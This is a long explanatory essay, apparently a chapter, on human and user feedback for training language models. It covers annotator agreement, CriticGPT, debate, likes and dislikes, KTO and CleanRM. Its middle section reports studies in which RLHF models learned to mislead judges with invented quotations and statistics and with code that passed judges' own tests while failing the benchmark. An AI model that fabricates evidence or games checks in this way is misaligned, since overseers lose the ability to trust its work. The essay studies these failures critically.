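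Raters can also agree because of pressure, which makes their agreement less useful. When two GlobalLogic raters gave different ratings, they met to reach a consensus. One rater told the Guardian that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. Casilli says in the same article that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. The rater who gave in might have been the only one who knew the subject, but the client would still see an excellent agreement rate.

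AI models can also agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a small astronomy pilot, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from paper abstracts. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was only 0.17. Two leading AI models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other, but no model agreed with either set of human labels well enough to count as reliable. Models trained on much of the same text may share the same errors.

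Clearer rules may not help when the question is a matter of professional judgement. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Without any information about the expert, the model gave exactly the same score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. They then edited the model using a few of the expert's scores and a description of the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts.

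Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the accounts may be rationalisations. Another possible explanation is that the editing technique was designed to change single facts in a model and may work poorly with long descriptions. But if the experts' accounts do leave out part of what they go by, that is a problem for companies that pay professionals to write marking criteria.

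Even a perfectly informed expert is not always the right person to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may apply the developer's judgement to more answers than its staff could read, provide evidence about which answer is better, or have the authority to decide. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly because they agreed with its researchers, fit the first role. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, come closer to the second.

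Subject knowledge matters most when an annotator's judgement is used as evidence of whether an answer is correct. A cardiologist can say whether an answer recommends a safe dose. But patients should help decide whether it begins with the odds of survival or the options for treatment, and a medical degree gives no special authority on that question.

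## Answers that annotators cannot check in time

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, which on a flat screen looked like a grasp to the people choosing the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

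Nobody needs special knowledge to recognise a grasp. In the same project, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 choices in less than an hour, because a backflip is easy to judge. The grasping task went wrong because the clips did not show depth, so a real grasp and a fake one looked alike. More judgements could not have trained the reward model to distinguish them.

Casper and colleagues consider cases where annotators lack information tractable, because a developer can show them more of it, but they add that too little time or attention can have the same effect. An annotator with three minutes for a 4,000-word text, for example, can read only part of it.

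### Errors that people miss without a deadline

Removing the time limit alone does not solve the problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's annotators looked for faults in summaries, each covering one aspect of a text of about 1,500 to 2,900 words. The annotators had no time limit and were told to work long enough to find every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases.

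Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. The annotator who wrote each one planted a hard-to-detect flaw, recorded it, and later checked whether other people had found it. They found it only 27% of the time.

Casper and colleagues cite this study as showing that people with unlimited time miss over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The 27% figure is worse still, but it concerns summaries that people wrote to mislead. The model's own summaries had no list of known errors, so no one could calculate what share people missed. Unaided annotators found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, and annotators who could see AI-written criticisms found fault with 78%, so unaided people probably missed a good deal.

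The instructions also told annotators to read only as much of the text as they needed. Someone who stops early can't know what the rest contains. The study therefore measures how people work without time pressure, which may be much worse than the best they could do.

Annotators found it harder to criticise summaries written by better models. They could find nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, compared with over 30% of the strongest model's. Much of this difference must be real improvement, but when Saunders and colleagues looked only at summaries with known faults, the stronger models' faults were also harder for an AI critic to identify.

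### More convincing, but no more correct

RLHF may reinforce the kinds of error that annotators miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers that models gave before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering test, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges had three minutes, but the texts averaged nearly 4,000 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. The 35 judges were all native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The researchers dropped another ten after a training phase, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model.

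In the programming test, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether the program was actually correct.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of two chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

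| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's verdicts that were correct, before and after RLHF | 57.1%, 41.5% | 59.2%, 51.8% | 68.7%, 54.3% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

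Judges accepted more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more correct. With the specialised reward model, the judges did worse than chance. With both reward models, they accepted most of the wrong answers to questions, so a majority vote among more judges would probably not have helped.

Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible judges don't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of all judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF.

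Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One answer about academic publishing included made-up quotations full of dollar figures, and the judge accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it.

The later model's programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout let people find the mistake.

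As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually right or the program passed every test. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### How far the result applies

The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The deadlines were short, though the researchers took them from earlier studies. The judges only had to say whether an answer was correct, and requiring them to point to a mistake might have made them look harder. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit, since a developer with 34 tests would normally use more than two. However, the reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

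The question-answering experiment has a more serious weakness, which the paper does not mention. The training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average length, and by an AI model's estimate, the remaining text was too short to settle the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The reward models did not see the story. The models could therefore learn little about accuracy, and a persuasive argument was the best way to earn a high score. The researchers later said they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

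A later rerun gave a newer model and its reward model the full stories. RLHF then raised the share of correct answers to about 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The rerun tested only the general reward model and had no human judges. But the newer model did not show the original pattern even when the stories were cut again, which suggests the result depends heavily on details of the set-up. This criticism applies less to the programming experiment, although the experiment's code also cut off the problem description in about a third of cases.

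The human verdicts are still informative, because people with relevant experience accepted fluent wrong answers under a deadline even though they tried at least as hard as before. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of how often a company's ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

### CriticGPT: an assistant for annotators

Checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding one, so the main remedy is to give annotators an AI assistant that points out possible faults. When Saunders and colleagues showed annotators eight criticisms written by a model, the annotators found the planted flaws 45% of the time instead of 27%, and took little extra time. The criticisms also lowered their average mark for the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so this help could change the scores that a reward model learns from.

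OpenAI applied the idea to code by training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several AI-written critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. They agreed less about which critique was better when the code was unaltered, and critics trained only on those judgements performed badly.

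The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. They put gaps in people's knowledge of particular programming libraries second, and the difficulty of some bugs third. This suggests that 50 minutes was enough time to find many of the bugs, but that people stopped looking too soon.

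CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors preferred its critiques to a person's 63% of the time, compared with over 80% for planted bugs. The test favoured people, because its natural bugs were all ones that an annotator had already noticed. It could not include errors that everyone had missed, which matter most here.

Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. Their colleagues preferred the edited critiques to those written by an unaided person 60% of the time. These human–AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by filtering out bad criticism.

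### The critic's false alarms

In one example, CriticGPT reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT correctly reported this security hole, but it also criticized the function for being unable to write to files, although nobody had asked for that ability.

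OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points less often than ChatGPT, but more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT also did both more often than people working alone. The paper also reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that did not exist.

The researchers could adjust this by generating up to 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

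$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best chatbot. Finding out would have meant collecting new data and training a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

They also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's real training data, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem in an answer that an annotator had rated "flawless", they asked people to review the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator checked "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

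The contrast somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% comes from answers the critic had flagged as suspicious. Some reviewers may also have believed a false alarm. But flagging suspicious answers is useful in itself, because a company can't afford to pay people to recheck every answer.

CriticGPT's approach helped least on hard competition problems at the limit of the model's own ability. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either, and an early critic gave them no significant help. The researchers gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, and they suspect that this was too few, because they had needed many attempts to get a correct program from ChatGPT.

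The study also did not train a chatbot on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot, but warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases. If every annotator uses the same critic, the errors it tends to miss become a systematic bias in the data.

### Code review since CriticGPT

Later work confirms that AI critics find real faults in code, and extends this to much larger programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding agent. They say CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had such access.

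They judge a reviewer's comments by their expected value to the programmer:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{savings} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a correct warning saves 30 minutes, any warning takes 5 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 10. If 60% of the warnings are correct, each warning saves the programmer 9 minutes on average. If only 30% are correct, each loses the programmer 3 minutes. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. But for the automated checks used in training its models, it tolerated false alarms to catch more mistakes.

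By October 2025 the reviewer was checking over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is a reasonable sign that many comments were useful, though people sometimes change code that was fine. The measure also leaves out bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so it may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make. They found the reviewer about as useful on Codex's code as on people's. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's code and 53% of its comments on people's. But when they limited the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code. Their test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal errors that both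 the reviewer and people miss.

### When people follow a wrong assistant

The evidence on people who use AI help to reach a verdict is less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined how people judged sentences with an AI model's help when the model's confidence was low. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences it had got wrong than they would have without help. Showing them two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this effect.

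*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of the problem. Help based on an AI model's top two answers did not make people less accurate overall, but it added little when the model was wrong. The study used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got right, people were 25 points less accurate with a method based on subtasks than with the top-two method.

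By 2026 leading models outperform most annotators on many technical tasks, so following the assistant will often improve an individual verdict, but it also makes the annotators less independent. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and all five annotators follow it, their majority verdict is also right 90% of the time. Five people who are each right only 80% of the time, but make independent mistakes, reach a correct majority 94% of the time. Real annotators' mistakes are never fully independent, so the benefit of working separately would be smaller in practice. A developer who measures only each assisted annotator's accuracy will not notice the loss of independence.

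### Letting models argue

Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. It is meant to help the judge recognise a flaw that they would not have found alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded people's opinions before the debate to measure what they learned from it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Weaker AI models did not correct themselves as people did, which is a reason for caution about replacing annotators with a cheaper model.

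Debate has a mixed record on the kind of long-text questions that Wen and colleagues used. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early experiments often found no improvement over simple alternatives, and argues that a contest of persuasion demands too much of the judge. In its method, the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. Like the white lines for the people judging the robot hand, this changes what the judge has to look at.

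Methods that help annotators catch one model's errors may fail on a stronger successor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) discusses earlier research that compared ways of supervising a stronger AI system in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

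## What a like or dislike can tell a model

Unlike CriticGPT's critiques, which pointed to the fault in an answer, a thumbs-down click shows only that someone was dissatisfied, so the developer has to work out why. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey, offers a way to measure the missing information.

### How much information a click carries

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. If a share $p$ of clicks are likes, the average click carries

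$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when likes and dislikes are equally common. If 90% of clicks are likes, the average is 0.47 bits. The developer could have predicted most of those likes, so each carries only about 0.15 bits, while each of the rarer dislikes carries 3.3.

Identifying one of 16 equally likely faults takes 4 bits, since $\log_2 16 = 4$. The 3.3 bits in a dislike are all about whether the user was dissatisfied. If all 16 faults are equally likely to draw a dislike, a dislike leaves each of them as likely as before. If one fault draws a dislike 80% of the time and the other 15 do so 20% of the time, a dislike raises the chance that the first fault is to blame from 6% to 21%. The developer can use this only if they already know those rates.

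Four dislikes of the same response still don't show what was wrong with it. In a game of twenty questions, each question can halve the possibilities because the player chooses it based on the earlier answers, whereas users who click a feedback button all answer the same question.

A preference comparison also has two outcomes, so it too carries at most one bit. It usually comes closer to that limit than a like or dislike does, because the developer can pair answers of similar quality, which makes the choice hard to predict. A comparison that splits annotators 73 to 27 carries 0.84 bits.

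### One flawed answer

Suppose someone at an altitude of 3,000 metres asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. The chatbot compliments the question and correctly says that water boils at about 90°C at that height. It then concludes that the egg will need less time than at sea level, which is wrong because cooler water cooks an egg more slowly. It ends with two paragraphs on the history of breakfast. The user clicks the thumbs-down button.

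| What the developer doesn't know | Some possibilities |
|---|---|
| Which part was at fault | The wrong conclusion, the compliment, the history, the use of Celsius |
| How serious the fault was | It ruined breakfast, or it was slightly irritating |
| What the user wanted | The time for a soft egg, the time for a hard egg, the same answer in one line |
| Whether the answer was to blame | A slow connection or an earlier answer may have annoyed the user |

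Training the chatbot to make this answer less likely discourages the correct boiling point along with the wrong conclusion. A four-word comment, "more time, not less", would show which sentence was wrong and how to fix it. A user who didn't know the physics might have clicked thumbs-up.

With many likes and dislikes, a developer can learn which features of an answer people like on average. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clicks, half of them on answers that open with a compliment. Users like 90% of the answers without a compliment and 88% of those with one. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and if the answers are otherwise similar, compliments slightly reduce approval. But about ten of every 12 dislikes on answers with compliments would have occurred even without the compliment, and the developer can't tell which ones.

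The average can also hide opposite tastes. If compliments raised the like rate from 90% to 92% among three-fifths of users and lowered it from 90% to 82% among the rest, the overall rate would fall to the same 88%. Removing the compliments would then increase total likes, even though most users prefer them.

### What people think the buttons are for

These calculations assume that everyone who clicks is answering the same question, but *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise. Working with the online marketplace eBay, the researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. They also tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users, who imagined a problem with an AI feature and showed how they would report it.

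The participants recognised the thumbs and readily used them to report unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For problems that seemed more serious, such as harmful answers, some looked instead for a "report" option or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. Dislikes may therefore undercount some of the worst failures.

Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some thought the thumbs rated that item and others thought they rated the whole feature. Opinions varied more when a feature produced both text and a list of recommended products. A user who dislikes the feature may therefore click thumbs-down on a good answer, and training would penalize that answer.

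Product design also affects the data. Some products asked for only negative feedback on phones but for both positive and negative on the web, so their like rates would depend partly on which device people used.

Asking users for a reason is an obvious improvement. Frik and colleagues tested a form with eight preset reasons and a text box. Choosing one of eight equally common reasons would add 3 bits of information, but the participants' behaviour suggests a smaller gain. Those who picked "Stereotyping or bias" also picked "Offensive or inappropriate", so the second choice added little. Several took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger, and some doubted that they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. Most either weren't sure they could select more than one reason or wrongly assumed that they couldn't.

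A five-star scale was less popular than the thumbs, and one participant complained of "too many shades of gray". The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs, with optional reasons and comments, and adding a separate way to report problems. The study had only 13 participants, too few to show how common each misunderstanding is. People also probably fill in a form more carefully in an interview than they would at home.

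### How strongly people feel

Likes, dislikes and comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another. In Casper and colleagues' example, everyone sees type A answers as worth 1. The 40% of people who recognise the value of type B answers see them as worth 10, and everyone else sees them as worth 0.

| What the developer collects | Type A | Type B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
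| Average perceived worth | 1 | 4 | B |
| Comparisons of A with B | Wins 60% | Wins 40% | A |
| Likes from people who like anything worth more than 0 | 100% | 40% | A |
| Likes from people who like only answers worth 5 or more | 0% | 40% | B |

If B were worth 1,000 instead of 10 to the people who recognise it, its average would be 400, but the last three rows would not change.

Another problem with likes is that each user decides how good an answer must be to deserve one. In this example, 40% of users like B, whether they are strict or lenient, while every lenient user likes A and no strict user does. B therefore gets more likes than A only if fewer than 40% of users are lenient. The ranking depends on the users' standards, which the developer can't see. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers. But a user can dislike two bad answers, while a comparison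 can't record that both are bad.

### Training on likes and dislikes alone

The main argument for binary feedback is that it is plentiful. Users give it without payment while using a product, whereas a comparison requires someone to read two answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a language model on binary labels alone. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

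KTO does without a separate reward model. It works out an implied reward for each answer from how far training has changed the answer's probability:

$$r=\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

This is the same ratio that appears in RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting point. KTO then gives the answer a value, which depends on its label:

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the label is a like}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if the label is a dislike}\end{cases}$$

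The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average of $\lambda-v$ over all the labelled answers, where $\lambda$ is the weight for the answer's label. The terms work as follows:

- $z_0$ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from its start. A liked answer gains value only as its implied reward rises relative to this drift, so making everything in the data more probable achieves little.
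- $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ controls how soon the curve flattens out. A common setting is 0.1.
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for likes (desirable answers) and dislikes (undesirable ones).

Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 1 and an answer's implied reward is 11. (The answer has become about 60,000 times as probable, which can happen through small changes at each word, because they multiply over a long answer.) Then $\beta(r-z_0)$ is 1. If the user liked the answer, its value is 0.73 and its loss is 0.27. If the user disliked it, the two numbers swap. Training can reduce the loss by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable.

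The weights compensate for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the likes a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of the dislikes. If 90% of clicks are likes, each dislike should count six to nine times as much as a like.

The shape of the curve gives KTO some protection against mistaken clicks. An answer affects training most when $\beta(r-z_0)$ is near zero. At −4, where the model has come to assign a liked answer a very low probability, the answer's influence is only about 7% of the maximum. If the like was a mistake, it should have little influence. But the answer may be unusual and deserve its like, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can fail to learn from hard examples that matter.

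KTO's link to psychology is looser than its name suggests. Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles for money, and the paper acknowledges that people almost certainly judge text differently. Prospect theory also holds that losses affect people more than equal gains, but the recommended weights slightly favour likes. KTO's performance is a better argument for it than its link to psychology.

### KTO against methods that use pairs

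Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO mainly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that also avoids a separate reward model but needs pairs of answers. For KTO, they split each pair and labelled the preferred answer a like and the other a dislike. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For one model, they also tried KTO with only one answer from each pair, which halved the data and left nothing to compare. These are that model's scores on four tests:

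| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO with one answer per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 40.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 44.1% | 52.6% | 49.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1% | 30.9% | 30.7% |

In another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the liked answers. So KTO doesn't need a balanced mix of likes and dislikes, which is useful because products rarely collect one.

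Contradictory data may explain part of KTO's lead. When people disagree about the same two answers, DPO can leave a model favouring the one the minority preferred, if the model strongly favoured it to begin with. KTO, with equal weights, moves the model towards the majority's choice. This helps when the minority were careless, but does harm when they were the only ones who understood the subject. The KTO paper warns that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

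These labels came from datasets in which a person or an AI model had judged several answers, not from a thumbs button, so a "dislike" meant only that the answer was the worse of two. The experiments show that a training method can work without paired answers, but not that users' clicks are as informative as annotators' comparisons.

Later tests of KTO have had mixed results. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that KTO and DPO differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of seven scores when models were trained on programs that had passed or failed tests. *Bathys* (2026), which describes an AI web-search agent, reports that KTO gave better and more stable results than DPO. It adds that the two methods received the same material in different forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training formula.

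Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how models perform on material unlike what they were trained on. They trained a Llama model with KTO on summaries of Reddit posts, without supervised fine-tuning first. An AI judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 79% of the time for Reddit posts but only 41% for news articles. KTO did better on safety, where a model trained on answers about cybercrime gave safe answers to 76% of prompts about violence, compared with 58% for DPO. Overall, the training method mattered less than whether the researchers adapted the model to the new material.

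*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a controlled study of 51 algorithms including KTO, found that the ranking of such methods can also reverse as models get larger. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes one of KTO's successors, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model as if it were sorting answers into thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

Developers thus have several workable ways to train on binary labels. The harder problem is getting labels that are worth training on.

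### Correcting unreliable clicks

Users sometimes dislike good answers and like bad ones. If a developer knew how often each mistake occurred, it could correct for them. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a good answer gets a dislike, and $\nu$ the probability that a bad answer gets a like. Then

$$P(\text{like})=(1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{good})+\nu$$

Suppose 66% of the clicks on some group of answers are likes. If both error rates are 10%, solving for $P(\text{good})$ gives 70%. But if the bad answers in the group sound convincing and get likes half the time, only 40% of the answers are good. A developer that applied the same error rates to every kind of answer would therefore misjudge how many answers in some groups are good.

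In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose using a few reliable labels to estimate the two rates separately for each answer. These labels made up 5% of the training data in their main experiments. A small neural network estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every answer with an unreliable label, and the formula converts these estimates into corrected labels. The researchers train the network so that the corrected labels match the reliable ones as closely as possible on similar answers. They then train a reward model with a modified loss that, if the estimated rates are right, equals on average the loss from the true labels.

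They used a statistic called $R^2$ to measure how well each reward model predicted the true labels. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

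On HelpSteer, the uncorrected labels produced a reward model worse than guessing. CleanRM's score on that dataset fell from 0.343 to 0.100 when the researchers used one error rate for all answers instead of estimating a separate rate for each, so nearly half of its improvement over uncorrected labels came from the separate estimates. Correcting the rewards used to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters also raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.665 to 0.794.

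However, Pan and colleagues simulated the clicks. They took ratings from existing datasets as the truth and flipped some of them, with probabilities that depended on how a model scored the answer. Real errors also depend on who is clicking and what they think the button is for, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on real clicks.

The formula also requires $\mu+\nu$ to be less than 1. When the sum is 1, good and bad answers get likes equally often, so the clicks contain no information about quality. When it is higher, a like is evidence that the answer is bad. This could happen on subjects where wrong answers sound more convincing than right ones. It may have happened with the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment who did worse than chance on long texts.

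For technical answers, the reliable labels would have to come from people who know the subject. CleanRM might reduce the number of answers experts need to check, but it still depends on their labels.

### What a fuller complaint adds

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to measure how much a developer would gain if users said what was wrong. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. An AI model then made four damaged versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or inverting a step of logic.

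The same model wrote three complaints about each error, in the style of a hurried user. One only called the answer wrong, another named the problem, and the third gave the fix. The researchers asked a large model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise the damaged answers, with or without a complaint, and a stronger AI judge checked whether the error was gone.

| What the model learned from the complaint | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
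|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no complaint) | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Without feedback, the large model left 13.7% of the errors in place. Telling it only that there was a problem removed about a quarter of those failures, naming the problem removed nearly half, and giving the remedy removed about two-thirds. For the small model, the proportions were a fifth, a third and three-fifths. A bare complaint, the nearest equivalent of a dislike, therefore helped, but a remedy removed about three times as many failures.

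(The paper isn't consistent about all of these figures. Its main text gives the small model's first and last rates as 42.7% and 77.9%. It tested the two vaguer complaints on only 400 damaged answers each, and an appendix gives the large model 84.9% and 90.9% for those, against 81.7% with no complaint.)

Telling a model that its answer is wrong, without saying how, could even do harm. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, the large model fixed 79.6% of the answers with this feedback and 84.8% with none. The difference may be chance, since the group had only about 100 answers, but a model that isn't told what the mistake was may well change the wrong thing.

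A capable model can find most of these errors without any feedback, so a dislike could be useful even though it doesn't identify the fault. A developer could use dislikes to choose which answers to recheck, then have a model look for the error. This would work for the egg answer, where the mistake is a matter of physics, but it would not reveal whether the user wanted a soft egg or a hard one.

Conditions in the experiment were more favourable than in real life, because every answer contained a planted error and every complaint was correct. The models also revised their answers on the spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect training on the feedback to bring similar benefits, but they did not test this.

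### Complaints and praise in real chats

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less optimistic after examining what people write to chatbots. They labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from a free service that recorded its users' chats. In the longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, which was usually a complaint, a correction or a rephrased request, and rarely praise.

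Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were worse on average than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users trying to jailbreak the chatbot (get it to break its safety rules), who praised it to encourage harmful answers. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to demanding questions. Whether praise should count for or against an answer in training can therefore depend on which website it came from.

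Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints was useful. A stronger model rewrote answers that LMSYS users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model scored the complaint-based version higher in only 19% of cases, rising to 48% when its input included the complaint. Training on the content of complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

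Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges for such disappointing results. In their own experiment, an AI judge preferred the large model's revisions without feedback to those with it, by 37.8% to 27.2%, although the revisions with feedback had fixed more errors. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had removed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. The revisions without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favoured.

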